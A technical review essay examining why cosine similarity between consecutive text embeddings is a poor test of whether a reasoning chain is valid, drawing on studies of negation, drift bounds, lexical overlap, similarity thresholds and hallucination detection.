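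Making the score more sensitive to "not" would not solve the problem, because the word's effect on validity depends on the whole step. For example, this argument is valid: everyone at the meeting signed the letter, and Ana did not sign it, so Ana was not at the meeting. Deleting either "not" would make it invalid. Yet a score that fell whenever only one of two neighbouring documents contained "not" would penalise the valid version.

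There may also be a limit to how much logical detail a single vector can hold before it becomes less useful for its main purpose. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (Ralev, Baral and colleagues, 2026) draws on a geometric analysis of image-and-text encoders by Kang and colleagues. If a sentence's vector must stay close to the vectors of the things it mentions, it has to be roughly their sum, scaled to length 1. A sum is the same in any order. For example, if "dog" is (1, 0, 0), "bit" is (0, 1, 0) and "man" is (0, 0, 1), then "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" both add up to (1, 1, 1). An encoder that only added word vectors would therefore give the two sentences a cosine similarity of 1.

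From this they derive an informal theorem about any encoder that gives each text one vector, compares texts only by cosine, and keeps sentences close to their parts by some margin. For every such encoder, there are pairs of sentences that differ only in negation, in who does what to whom, or in which adjective goes with which noun, and that no fixed cosine margin can separate from paraphrases. Ralev and colleagues do not give a full proof for text but refer to the earlier proofs, which assume ideal conditions that real encoders meet only approximately. The theorem is also only about whether such pairs exist, not how common they are.

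Their experiment suggests the tension is real. They trained four encoders on questions and answers, with and without about 24,000 extra examples that taught the encoder to separate near-identical sentences with different meanings. The extra examples lowered the cosine similarity for negated sentences and reversed spatial relations, with less clear gains for swapped roles. But all four encoders got worse at finding relevant documents in collections they had not trained on. Scores on a standard measure of ranking quality fell by 8 to 9 per cent for three encoders and by 40 per cent for the fourth. Training took about four minutes per encoder, so longer or gentler training might reduce the loss.

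### Drift

Even topical coherence is not safe over a long chain. Cosines do not obey a simple rule of addition, but angles do: the angle between the first and third vectors is at most the sum of the angles along the way. Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, turns this into a bound on cosines. If neighbouring documents have similarities a and b, the similarity of the two outer documents is at least

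ab − √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

With a = b = 0.9, this lower bound is 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62. Schubert also shows that the outer similarity cannot exceed ab plus the same square root, so here it lies between 0.62 and 1.

A cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 25.8 degrees. Adding that angle once per step extends the bound to longer chains. The last column of the table shows a milder case, in which every change of direction is at right angles to all the earlier ones, so the similarities multiply.

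| Steps, each with similarity 0.9 | Largest possible angle between the ends | Guaranteed similarity of the ends | Similarity if the values multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.8° | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 51.7° | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 77.5° | 0.22 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 103.4° | −0.23 | 0.66 |

After seven steps, the largest possible angle reaches 180 degrees, so the step scores no longer guarantee any minimum similarity between the first and last documents. These are worst cases, in which every step turns in the same direction. Encoders that use only a small part of the similarity scale may never produce a value as low as −0.23. The product of the step similarities falls more slowly, but it is down to 0.12 after twenty steps.

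Strict entailment does not weaken over many steps in this way. If M follows from A, and X follows from M together with R, then X follows from A and R. Bolzano proved this for his own relation, and Tarski made a similar principle one of his basic conditions on consequence, that whatever follows from the consequences of some premises also follows from the premises themselves. A valid proof of four hundred steps therefore supports its conclusion as firmly as a proof of four. Some philosophers reject the principle for vague language. Removing one grain from a heap seems to leave a heap, but repeating that step leads to the absurd conclusion that a single grain is a heap. Everyday entailment, as Korman and colleagues define it, is not transitive either. These exceptions concern when a long series of good steps makes a good argument, but similar documents need not form good steps in the first place.

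The bound therefore proves that high similarity between neighbours does not guarantee that the last document is still on the subject of the first. But a chain that moves far from its starting point can still be valid. For example, a sound argument can begin with the spectrum of a star and end with the age of the universe. Checking the similarity of the first and last documents would detect drift, but it would also flag this sound argument.

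### Repetition

The easiest way to get a perfect score is to fill the chain with copies of one document. Every pair of neighbours then has a cosine of 1, so the mean, minimum and product are also 1. If the embeddings only count words, the score stays perfect even when some documents repeat the whole text several times. Schubert points out that such repetition lengthens a document's vector but leaves every cosine unchanged.

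The chain "Fido is a dog, so Fido is a dog" gets a perfect score and is valid, though useless. Under Tarski's conditions, the consequences of a set of claims include the claims themselves. The same is true of Bolzano's relation, except when the claims cannot all be true. The problem is that repetition without any inference already gets the maximum score, so new information can only lower the score or leave it unchanged. A program that selects documents to maximise similarity will therefore tend to select near-duplicates.

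Repetition can also hide a bad step. Suppose a chain states the same premise nine times, then draws a conclusion that does not follow and has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the premise. Eight of the nine links have a similarity of 1, so the mean is 0.92. The minimum is still 0.3, which reveals the bad step.

But the minimum can also rise without the reasoning improving. A cosine of 0.3 is an angle of about 72.5 degrees. Two linking documents could divide that jump into three equal turns of about 24 degrees, each with a cosine of 0.91. If the collection contains documents in suitable positions, the minimum rises from 0.3 to 0.91, even though the linking documents need only cover topics in between and need not supply any reason for the conclusion.

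### Searching for a path through noisy language

A program that searches a large archive for a chain has many chances to find such linking documents. *On the Possibilities and Limitations of Multi-hop Reasoning Under Linguistic Imperfections* (Khashabi, Sadeqi Azer and colleagues, 2019) studies a mathematical version of this problem with two networks. The first is a hidden network of n concepts, with links between concepts that really are related. To answer whether a metal spoon conducts heat, a reasoner would follow the links from the spoon to metal and from metal to conducting heat. The second is a network of words, which is all that a program has access to.

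The network of words is a noisy copy of the network of concepts:

- Each concept becomes λ words or phrases, such as "potato chips" and "crisps".
- Words for related concepts get a link with probability p₊, which is less than 1 because texts leave things out.
- Words for unrelated concepts get a false link with a small probability p₋.
- A similarity test decides whether two words mean the same. It misses a true match with probability ε₊, and makes a false match, such as between the bat that flies and the bat used in sport, with probability ε₋.

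Given two words, the program must tell whether their concepts are d links apart or not connected at all. A simple program looks for a path between the words no longer than some limit. A false link or a false match joins two unrelated words with probability q = p₋ + ε₋ − p₋ε₋.

For short paths and little noise, this can work. Let B be the largest number of concepts within d links of any one concept. The guarantee applies when

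q × B² < 1/(2eλ²n)

where e is about 2.718. The accuracy it promises rises as texts leave out fewer true links and falls as paths get longer. The condition is severe, though. For 2,855 concepts with three words each, and ten concepts within reach, it allows an average of fewer than three false links among some 37 million pairs of words.

The negative results start at much higher noise, but this is still only slightly more than one false link per word on average. Specifically, q must be at least c/(λn), where c is a constant greater than 1 and λn is the number of words. Random networks above that density have short paths between almost any two points, so once d is of the order of log n, the simple program almost surely reports every pair as connected. If the noise is greater by another factor of about log n, and d exceeds log n, no program given only the network of words can do the task reliably.

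Khashabi and colleagues illustrated this with a film database of 2,855 entries and 4,682 links. They treated it as the network of concepts and generated noisy networks of words from it. At low noise, they could easily tell closely connected entries from unconnected ones. When the chance of a false link rose above about 0.0001, almost every pair of words had a very short path between them.

Some of the model's assumptions favour similarity. Its links have no direction and any path counts as good reasoning, so reversed steps and missing premises cannot arise, yet similarity still fails over long distances. The model may overstate this failure because its errors are random. An encoder's false matches are likely to join texts on neighbouring subjects, which would create fewer shortcuts across the network than random errors would.

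The theorems also concern finding out whether a connection exists, rather than checking a chain someone has written. For similarity scores, they imply that the existence of a smooth path in a large collection is poor evidence of a real connection, which fits German and colleagues' remark that their program can join unrelated documents. Khashabi and colleagues also predicted that the multi-hop methods of the time would not get past a few steps. But the proof limits only programs that work from the noisy network. A program that captures more of each sentence's meaning starts with fewer false links, and Khashabi and colleagues recommend such richer representations.

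### A proxy need not be a proof

A defender of consecutive similarity can accept all of this and reply that the score can be useful without being proof. A thermometer reading does not prove that a patient has an infection, but doctors find it useful. Likewise, if valid chains usually score higher than invalid ones, the score is informative even though reversals and copies can also score high.

The reply is correct, but its value depends on which mistakes occur. Suppose a collection has 100 valid chains and 100 invalid ones. Of the invalid chains, 80 are jumbles of unrelated documents that all score lower than any valid chain, and 20 are reversals of typical valid chains. The AUC is 1 against the jumbles and 0.5 against the reversals, which makes 0.9 overall. If the threshold is just below the lowest valid score, 120 chains pass, and 83 per cent of them are valid. With 20 jumbles and 80 reversals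 instead, the AUC is 0.6 and only 56 per cent of the chains that pass are valid, although the score works the same way in both collections. A stricter threshold would not help, because it would remove valid chains and reversals at about the same rate.

Some invalid chains score as high as valid ones, so a high score cannot guarantee that a chain is valid. It could still show that a chain is probably valid, but only to someone who knows how often each kind of mistake occurs.

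Support comes in degrees, as similarity does, and in Bolzano's theory changing one word can alter the degree sharply. Suppose the number of eggs in a nest is odd and strictly between 1 and 10. Three of the possible numbers, 3, 5, 7 and 9, are prime, so the premises support "the number is prime" to degree 0.75. If "odd" is changed to "even", the possibilities are 2, 4, 6 and 8, of which only 2 is prime, so the support falls to 0.25. To track support, cosine similarity would also have to fall sharply when a word was replaced with its opposite, but in *ALEE* antonyms were among the changes that were harder for models to detect than negation.

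Ralev and colleagues use cosine similarity for a task that suits it, picking 100 candidate texts for a small second model to compare word by word. When trained together with the encoder, the second model could reliably distinguish sentences with small but crucial differences. It judges whether two texts mean the same thing, not whether one follows from the other, but a checker of reasoning would divide the work in the same way. It would use similarity to find the documents worth reading and another method to decide what follows from them.

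## Does the score fall when a single step is made wrong?

Researchers test which mistakes a similarity score misses by making a small edit that changes the meaning of a correct text and measuring how far its embedding moves. That distance limits how much a chain's score can change. Suppose a document has a cosine similarity of 0.80 with the next one in a chain, and an edit reverses its meaning but leaves the new version at 0.96 with the old. By Schubert's bounds, the new version's similarity to the next document could be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.94, so the score can rise as well as fall. If the edit moves the vector in a direction unrelated to the next document, the new similarity is the product of the two, about 0.77, and a drop that small could easily pass for ordinary variation between links.

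### Few words to reverse, many to restate

Changing "close" to "open" in the instruction "Close the valve before starting the pump" reverses its meaning. The Jaccard index, a common measure of lexical overlap, divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number that appear in either. The instruction and its reversal share five of seven words, which gives 0.71. A paraphrase of the original, "Don't start the pump until the valve is shut", shares only three of eleven words with it, which gives 0.27.

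In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, an audit of programs that compare texts by cosine, Frias (2026) argues that the difference comes from how people negate and restate sentences. A writer usually negates a sentence by adding or swapping a word or two, but has to choose new words to restate it. In the audit's collections of short instructions, natural reversals had an average overlap of about 0.72 with the originals, while full restatements had about 0.06. People can also contradict a sentence in entirely new words, or restate it by replacing one word with a synonym. But a score that mostly follows wording will usually be higher for a reversal than for a restatement.

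*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with an encoder called SONAR. A 44-word sentence about grants for Fulbright scholars states that additional funding "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gives a sentence whose cosine similarity to the original is 0.96, while changing it to "may not be available" gives 0.98. The negated sentence is closer to the original than the one that only sounds more confident. This is only one example, but the number of added words seems to matter more than their effect on the claim, since "very well" adds two words and "not" adds one.

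Other embedding models have the same problem as SONAR. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) compares a sentence about a polar bear study that may help fight obesity with a close paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", and with the sentence's negation. The paraphrase should be much closer to the original than the negation is, but with most of the general-purpose embedding models tested it was not.

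The problem is worse in longer documents. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) measured how much negating or otherwise altering a text moved its embedding, and found relatively small effects in full-length web text compared with short sentences. The documents in a chain are often longer than the sentences in these tests, so reversing one claim in a page of text may barely change the page's vector.

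### Separating wording from meaning

These examples suggest that embeddings cannot represent negation, but they do not establish it, because the reversals share most of their words with the original and the paraphrases share fewer. The encoder may have missed the change in meaning, or the difference in wording may have outweighed it. Lexical overlap is a confounder here because it varies with the property being tested and could produce the result by itself.

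Frias simulated a test in which someone writes natural reversals and natural restatements, then checks whether the restatements have higher cosines. The simulation used ten pairs of each kind on two tasks with nine encoder configurations, for a total of 18 tests. The AUC was exactly 0 in 13 of them and never above 0.04, so the reversals almost always had higher cosines than the restatements.

The remedy is a two-by-two design. For each original sentence, the collection contains four others. Two keep the original's decision and two reverse it. In each pair, one sentence is worded much like the original and the other is worded very differently.

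| | High lexical overlap | Low lexical overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | Shut the valve before starting the pump | Don't start the pump until the valve is shut |
| Opposite decision | Open the valve before starting the pump | Don't start the pump until the valve is open |

Both sentences in the first column have an overlap of 0.71 with the original, and both in the second have 0.27. Comparing sentences within a column therefore tests the effect of changing the decision while wording is held constant, and comparing within a row tests the effect of wording when the decision is the same. *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS* (2023) describes an older collection, *HEROS*, which pairs 1,000 sentences with versions that contain a synonym, an antonym, a typo, a random word or one of two kinds of negation. All of these versions have high overlap, so testers can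 compare small edits fairly, but the set has no restatements in new words.

Overlap is hard to match. When Frias first wrote the pairs by hand, the averages for the two decisions were 0.72 and 0.52 within a group that was supposed to have equal overlap. A language model then generated the final collection, with overlap balanced for each original sentence before any encoder was run. One task is to judge whether two hypotheses are really the same, and the other is to judge whether a constraint has survived a rewrite. Each task has ten original sentences and ten pairs in each of the four cells, for 80 pairs in all. The nine configurations came from seven models, some run with more than one setting. One was the configuration in a working system, nomic-embed-text-v1.5 with its vectors cut to 256 numbers.

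All nine configurations distinguished high overlap from low overlap almost perfectly, with AUCs between 0.975 and 1. They were much less consistent at separating same from opposite decisions, with AUCs from 0.490 to 0.808 on one task (median 0.740) and from 0.440 to 0.815 on the other (median 0.728). The configuration from the working system performed at about chance, with AUCs of 0.535 and 0.440. Using its full-length vectors barely helped, so cutting them to 256 numbers was not the main cause of the low AUCs.

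The best encoders did much better on the comparison that matters most for negation, between complete reversals and paraphrases with the same high overlap. A BGE model reached an AUC of 0.900 on the hypotheses and 0.790 on the constraints, and mxbai reached 0.895 and 0.820. Three other configurations scored between 0.81 and 0.87 on the hypotheses. Across all configurations and tasks, 8 of the 18 results were above chance by more than sampling error would explain.

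The claim that embeddings cannot represent negation is therefore too strong. With overlap held constant, reversing a sentence's meaning moved the embedding further than restating it did in 29 of 36 comparisons. When overlap was not held constant, restating moved it further in all 180 comparisons, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3. Frias briefly treated this second result as a main finding, but withdrew it after a review showed that the pairs differed in overlap. In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, too, the shift that "not" caused in a phrase's vector ranked images with an AUC of 0.70, although "no" gave a weaker signal.

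The positive result needs as much caution as the negative one. The study is strong evidence that some encoders register reversals, but weak evidence of how well they do so. Each cell has only ten pairs, so most of the individual results are compatible with chance, and the 95 per cent interval for the best score of 0.900 runs from 0.73 to 1. The two best encoders rank highest because of the same few pairs, so they would probably do somewhat less well on new ones. One model wrote all the pairs, in the style of short software and clinical instructions, and one person labelled them.

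### What a fixed threshold does with these scores

An encoder can rank pairs well and still be of little use with a fixed threshold. Suppose that among high-overlap pairs, paraphrases score 0.95 and reversals 0.90, while among low-overlap pairs, restatements score 0.70 and contradictions 0.60. The ranking is perfect within each group, but a threshold of 0.92 rejects every restatement, and a threshold of 0.65 accepts every reversal. In Frias's data, the best thresholds for high-overlap and low-overlap pairs differed by 0.11 to 0.56, with a median of 0.26.

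LlamaIndex and LangChain, two libraries for building applications on language models, include components that use such thresholds, accepting an answer as correct at a cosine of 0.8 and treating a document as redundant at 0.95. Frias tested five thresholds from real products and code (0.30, 0.40, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.95) with every configuration on both tasks, and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good pairs accepted and the share of bad pairs rejected. A program that accepts everything scores 0.5. The 90 results ranged from 0.450 to 0.700, with a median of 0.525.

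At its default setting, the LlamaIndex component accepted between 42.5 and 85 per cent of wrong answers across the nine encoder configurations. When one document disagreed with another, the LangChain filter silently dropped it in 20 to 90 per cent of cases because it treated it as a duplicate. This would be especially damaging before a check on a chain of documents, since the filter could remove the source that contradicts a step. The components' own tests included no pair of texts that shared wording but differed in their decision.

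The audit tested a guard program in the working system that checked whether a rewritten instruction still had the same meaning and raised an alarm if the cosine fell below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 edits that broke the meaning, and it caught none because all scored at least 0.832. One edit changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" for patients who report chest tightness, and the two instructions had a cosine of 0.9608.

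The guard also passed all 15 faithful rewrites, so it approved reversals and faithful versions alike, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5. Raising the threshold would not have fixed this. Even a threshold tuned on the test data gave a balanced accuracy of only 0.573 on one set of edits and 0.550 on the other.

Some kinds of edit were harder to catch than negation. The AUC was 0.433 on the first set and 0.442 on the second for negated instructions, 0.160 and 0.067 for changes of quantity or unit, and 0 and 0.125 for weakening "must" to "should". These were natural edits without matched overlap, so the low values partly reflect the confounder. But a checker of reasoning would also have to handle natural edits, and changing "must" to "should" can make a valid step invalid.

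Frias committed in advance to testing two repairs and fixed every setting before the final evaluation. A score of 0.5 is chance. The first repair replaced the guard's encoder with mxbai and kept the threshold method. It scored 0.485 on the system's existing set of edits and 0.433 on a set written in a separate session that had no access to the earlier texts or code. The second combined the cosine with lexical overlap, so that a high cosine counted for less when two texts shared most of their words. Frias had predicted that this repair would pass, and it scored 0.750 on the existing set but 0.533 on the separately written one.

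The second repair failed because the link between wording and meaning had changed. In the existing set, faithful rewrites had overlaps between 0.11 and 0.50 with the originals, while the harmful edits averaged about 0.65, so low overlap was a sign of a faithful rewrite. In the new set, faithful rewrites ranged from 0.06 to 0.79. A team that tested only on its own examples would have released a guard that did little better than chance on someone else's. An off-the-shelf entailment model showed the same pattern, with an AUC of 0.831 on the existing set and 0.533 on the new one. Frias mentions encoders retrained on negation and hedging, such as the one in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025), as a possible way forward. The new set contained only 40 texts, written by a language model rather than an independent person, so these failures show that the repairs are unreliable but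 not how often they would fail elsewhere.

### Changes in word order, attributes and relations

Embeddings performed less well in a larger study that matched word overlap, Deng's *Computation Over Geometry* (2026). Deng used PAWS-X, a collection of sentence pairs that share almost all their words. Some pairs are paraphrases, while in others a change of word order changes the meaning, as in "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". Deng balanced the two kinds so that counting shared words would do no better than guessing, then tested nineteen encoders on 900 English pairs. Most had AUCs between 0.55 and 0.65, and the best reached 0.70.

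Both studies tested BGE models, so the lower scores probably result more from the kind of change than from worse encoders. "Withhold" and "administer" are different words, so an encoder can distinguish them even if it is not very sensitive to grammar. Swapping two names leaves the same words in the text. *ALEE* likewise found that embedding models detected negation more easily than swapped roles.

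*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar divide in two large recent encoders, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and the 12-billion-parameter KaLM. Each test had three texts: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shared much of the original's wording but had a different meaning. An encoder succeeded if it placed the original and the paraphrase closer to each other than either was to the distractor. Both encoders were nearly perfect when the distractor named a different person or thing, but did poorly when it changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation, such as who did what to whom. A reasoning step can depend on these details, as when the sponge chain moves from animals that are eaten to the animals that do the eating.

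Deng also tested whether the vectors contained the missing information even though cosine similarity did not detect it. A simple classifier given the two separate vectors did little better than chance. When a language model read both sentences together, the same type of classifier recovered the answer from the model's internal state with an AUC of about 0.90 to 0.96, for models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Replacing the second sentence with an unrelated one brought the AUC back to about 0.5, so the classifier was using the relation between the sentences. The limit therefore applies to comparing vectors made separately, at least with simple methods. More complex classifiers recovered part of the answer from separate encodings, but only with about forty times as many training pairs.

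Reading two texts together does not guarantee a high score. Three BGE rerankers, which are models that read a query and a document together to sort search results, scored between 0.89 and 0.94 on the same test. Three rerankers from other families scored between 0.55 and 0.64, probably because they were trained to judge relevance rather than sameness of meaning. Deng's classifier also shares a weakness with the cosine, because its score hardly changed when the two sentences were swapped.

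In one of Deng's experiments, a program answered 1,289 questions by finding the entry in a knowledge base with the highest cosine similarity to the question. The knowledge base included planted entries with the same words in a different order. For 300 further questions, it had no right answer, only an entry with a changed meaning. The program should have declined these questions, but it answered 99 per cent of them, always with the wrong entry. Adding a language model that read the question together with each of the ten closest entries cut this to between 45 and 61 per cent, depending on the setup.

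### Answers compared with their sources

So far the comparison has been between a text and an altered version of it. An answer and its source may differ far more in length and style. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, compares the two in systems that find documents and pass them to a language model, which writes an answer from them. The aim is to detect hallucinated answers, meaning answers that the documents do not support. One of the scores is

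score = 1 − (highest cosine between the answer and any of the documents)

so a higher score means that the answer is further from its sources and more suspicious. Sinha also tests a score from an entailment model, one from individual words, and the average of all three.

The study sets its threshold by conformal calibration, a statistical method that controls how many bad answers slip through:

1. Collect n hallucinated answers similar to those the program will meet.
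2. Compute their scores and sort them from lowest to highest.
3. Choose α, the share of hallucinated answers that the program may miss, such as 0.05.
4. Set the threshold equal to the score in position (n + 1) × α.
5. Flag every new answer whose score is at or above the threshold.

With 99 examples and α = 0.05, the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. A new hallucinated answer is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 places before, between and after the sorted scores. Only five of those places are below the threshold, so the chance of missing the answer is 5 per cent, and the coverage, the share of hallucinated answers caught, is 95 per cent. If the threshold's position among the sorted scores is not a whole number, rounding it down keeps the guarantee. Sinha rounds up, but with about 600 examples this makes almost no difference.

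The method works with any score, even a random number, provided that the new hallucinated answers come from the same source as the examples. With a random score, however, about 95 per cent of faithful answers would also be above the threshold and so be flagged. Calibration limits only the share of hallucinated answers that the program misses, not the share of faithful answers that it flags, and a user who wants to certify answers needs both to be low.

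Both rates were low on easy errors. Sinha created false answers to questions from the Natural Questions collection by swapping in the answers to other questions. The averaged score was 0.49 for false answers and 0.11 for faithful ones, with no overlap between the two groups. The threshold caught 95.8 per cent of the false answers with no false alarms. Similarity can detect this kind of mistake because an answer taken from another question is likely to be about something else.

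The harder errors came from *HaluEval*, a collection that Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) built with ChatGPT. They gave ChatGPT a question, the right answer and a supporting passage, and told it to write a plausible but wrong answer in each of two ways. They then had it choose the more plausible one. For example, one question asks which party the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972 belonged to. The right answer is "Conservative" and the hallucinated one is "Labour Party". ChatGPT wrote these errors on instruction and selected them for difficulty, although Sinha calls them real. They show how the score behaves when errors are hard to spot, but they don't show how often a language model makes such errors on its own.

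On HaluEval, the threshold caught 94.5 per cent of the hallucinated answers, close to the target of 95. It also flagged every faithful answer, so the only answers that passed were hallucinated. The average scores were 0.332 for hallucinated answers and 0.302 for faithful ones, and the threshold had to drop to 0.060 to catch nearly all of the hallucinated answers. The cosine score alone also flagged every faithful answer, as did one of OpenAI's large embedding models. A combination of two entailment models did better, flagging 57 per cent of the faithful answers at a coverage of 93 per cent.

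Accepting more misses helped very little. With a target coverage of 80 per cent, the false alarm rate was still 90 per cent. Flagging 80 per cent of answers at random would have given a false alarm rate of only 80 per cent.

To check that the hallucinated answers were detectable, Sinha gave GPT-4o-mini, a language model, the document and the answer and asked whether the answer was faithful. It wrongly flagged 7 per cent of the faithful answers, with a 95 per cent interval of 3.4 to 13.7 per cent. (An appendix puts the figure at 11 per cent.) But it caught only 67 per cent of the hallucinated answers, which is a serious weakness and also makes it unfair to compare its 7 per cent false alarm rate with the embeddings' 100 per cent. Sinha therefore estimated the embeddings' false alarm rate if they also caught 67 per cent, and got about 78 per cent. GPT-4o-mini's advantage is still very large,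 at about 71 percentage points.

Wording may also explain part of the result on HaluEval. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found that a score based only on word similarity to the reference answer had an AUC of 0.98 there. A real checker could not use this score, which requires the right answer, but the result shows that the right and wrong answers differ in their surface text. Length is one likely difference. The instruction to ChatGPT let the wrong answer be up to about five words longer than the right one, and *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found on three other question-answering collections that answer length alone could rival elaborate detection methods. A longer answer can repeat more of the source's words, which can bring its embedding closer to the source's. That might be why the few answers that passed Sinha's threshold were all hallucinated, although the study did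 not test this.

Errors that models make without being asked to are better evidence about ordinary use. RAGTruth contains answers and summaries from six language models, in which people have labelled the unsupported parts. At a coverage of 94.5 per cent, Sinha's averaged score wrongly flagged 87.7 per cent of the faithful texts. That is slightly better than flagging texts at random, although the test had only 65 faithful texts and the interval runs from 77 to 94.5 per cent. On a set of biographies written by GPT-3, an older model that tended to invent awards and dates, the score wrongly flagged 50 per cent of the faithful biographies, but there were only about twenty of them.

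RAGTruth is hard for other methods too. Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran 22 detectors on it, most of which used a language model's internal states rather than text similarity, and none did significantly better than chance. Sinha did not report the language-model judge's results on RAGTruth. The poor score for similarity on RAGTruth is a good reason not to rely on similarity to a source, but the evidence that another method can do much better comes only from HaluEval.

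## Do valid chains score differently from invalid ones?

Deliberately editing chains shows which mistakes a similarity score can miss, but not how common those mistakes are in the chains that programs assemble. Measuring that requires a large collection of chains that people have judged individually. Jhamtani and Clark, who supplied the forest-fire and sponge chains, built two such collections.

### Chains assembled by shared words

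The larger collection, eQASC, starts from 9,980 multiple-choice questions and a corpus of 17 million short facts. A program took each question together with its correct answer and assembled chains of two facts:

1. A search engine retrieved the 20 facts that best matched the question and answer.
2. For each of these, the program looked for up to four second facts. A second fact had to share a word with the first fact that was not in the question or answer. It also had to share a word with the question or answer that the first fact lacked.
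3. The program dropped pairs that had no word from the question or the answer.
4. It added up the search engine's scores for the two facts and kept the ten pairs with the highest totals.

Step 2 selects candidates with the same kind of word overlap as the forest-fire chain. Every candidate therefore has the overlap of a good chain, whether or not its reasoning is valid.

Three crowd workers then judged whether the two facts together made a reasonable chain of reasoning for the answer. By majority vote, they accepted only about 26 per cent of the 98,780 chains. Some of the rejected chains do support their conclusions, because a chain also counted as invalid if workers said one of its facts was enough by itself. Even so, word links all the way through a chain were clearly poor evidence that its reasoning was good.

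The labels are noisy. Pairs of workers agreed on 74 per cent of the chains, but two people who each labelled a random 26 per cent of the chains valid would agree on about 61 per cent. Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.37. No score could match such labels perfectly, and small differences between scores on this collection mean little.

Jhamtani and Clark tested the search-engine total from step 4 as a score for validity, and it had an AUC of 0.74. The score measures the facts' word overlap with the question and answer, not with each other, so the result concerns overlap in general rather than consecutive similarity. A BERT-based classifier given both facts and the conclusion together reached 0.87. A version given variables in place of repeated nouns ("X can cause Y, and Y can start Z") reached 0.85. Replacing the nouns lowered the AUC only slightly,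 as one would expect if validity depends largely on form.

The classifiers were trained on about 80,000 labelled chains and the search engine on none, so we cannot tell how much of the gap comes from reading the texts together and how much from training. The comparison is a little fairer on the smaller collection, eOBQA, because the classifiers were not trained on it. It contains the top two candidate chains for each of the 500 test questions in another question set, OpenBookQA. Of its 998 chains, 9.5 per cent are valid. The classifiers' AUCs stayed high, at 0.89 and 0.86, while the search-engine score's AUC fell to 0.58.

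One likely reason for the fall is that the search engine had already chosen these chains for their high scores. When every candidate has a lot of overlap, a user can learn little from the remaining differences. The same would probably happen with any program that selects documents by similarity and then checks the result the same way.

Wording still affects the better classifier. In 855 valid chains, crowd workers replaced a shared word or phrase with another that kept the chain valid, such as "frogs" for "amphibians". The classifier that read the full text gave exactly the same estimate after the change in only 0.23 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent for the classifier that saw variables. In a chain about tadpoles, replacing "metamorphosis" with "transformation" moved the full-text classifier's estimated probability by 0.21.

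### Chains as paths through embedding space

Embeddings themselves enter with Marín (2024), in *Geometric Analysis of Reasoning Trajectories*, who treats a chain as the path of a moving object. Each document's embedding is a position, and the change from one embedding to the next is the momentum. By analogy with mechanics, he defines

kinetic energy T = ½ |b − a|²

potential energy V = −cos(a, g)

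total energy H = T − V

where a and b are the embeddings of neighbouring documents and g is the embedding of the goal, which is the desired answer in one part of the paper and the question in another.

For vectors of length 1, the kinetic energy is consecutive similarity in another form. Multiplying out the square gives

½ |b − a|² = ½ (|a|² + |b|² − 2 a · b) = ½ (1 + 1 − 2 cos(a, b)) = 1 − cos(a, b)

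Scaled to length 1, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) become (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Their difference is (0.2, −0.2), which has a squared length of 0.08, so the kinetic energy is half that, 0.04. This equals 1 minus their cosine, 0.96, as it does for any two vectors of length 1. A smooth path with little kinetic energy is therefore a chain with high consecutive similarity. If the vectors are not scaled, the kinetic energy also depends on their lengths, which have no agreed relation to validity. Marín took his vectors from BERT, one of the encoders for which cosine can mislead badly.

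The total energy is harder to interpret. Its formula subtracts V, which is minus a similarity, so a document close to the goal raises the energy, while a small step lowers it. Low energy could therefore mean smooth reasoning or irrelevant reasoning. The program must also have computed something other than this formula, because the published energies are too low. T is never negative and a cosine is never below −1, so no step can have an energy below −1, and a chain of two facts has only a few steps. Yet Marín reports that most chains have energies between −9.5 and −9.0, and that a refined version of the energy centres between −60 and −70 for valid chains.

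His test set appears to be eOBQA. He used the 500 test questions of OpenBookQA and the same corpus of facts, and the degrees of freedom in one of his statistical tests imply 998 chains. If so, the set contains about 95 valid and 903 invalid chains.

The energies of valid and invalid chains overlap heavily, and Marín concedes that energy alone cannot determine whether a chain is valid. The averages differ, with a t-statistic of −6.53. If that test covered all 998 chains, the averages are about 0.7 standard deviations apart, which for bell-shaped distributions of equal width would mean an AUC of about 0.69. That would be a useful signal, and better than the search engine's 0.58. But using it requires knowing which class has the higher energy, since choosing the wrong direction would give an AUC of about 0.31. Marín reports in one passage that valid chains generally have higher and more variable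 energies, but in the abstract and a later passage that they have lower ones.

Step length, the paper's closest measure to consecutive similarity, did not differ detectably between valid and invalid chains (p = 0.81). Marín also reduced the embeddings to their three main dimensions of variation and compared the positions of the two groups. The effect sizes (differences in averages divided by the standard deviation) were 0.20, 0.05 and 0.21. If the distributions are bell-shaped, an effect size of 0.21 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.56.

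A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of these three coordinates into a probability, classified 90.48 per cent of the chains correctly. Marín takes this as a sign that the dimensions together can separate the classes. However, a program that ignored the coordinates and called every chain invalid would be equally accurate, because 903 of the 998 chains (90.48 per cent) are invalid.

This explanation is an inference from the figures in the two papers, but the effect sizes make it very likely. Without the coordinates, the odds are 903 to 95 that a chain is invalid. The differences in coordinates are so small that even all three dimensions together would outweigh those odds only for a chain more than seven standard deviations towards the valid side. Almost no chain lies that far out, so the regression would call all of them invalid.

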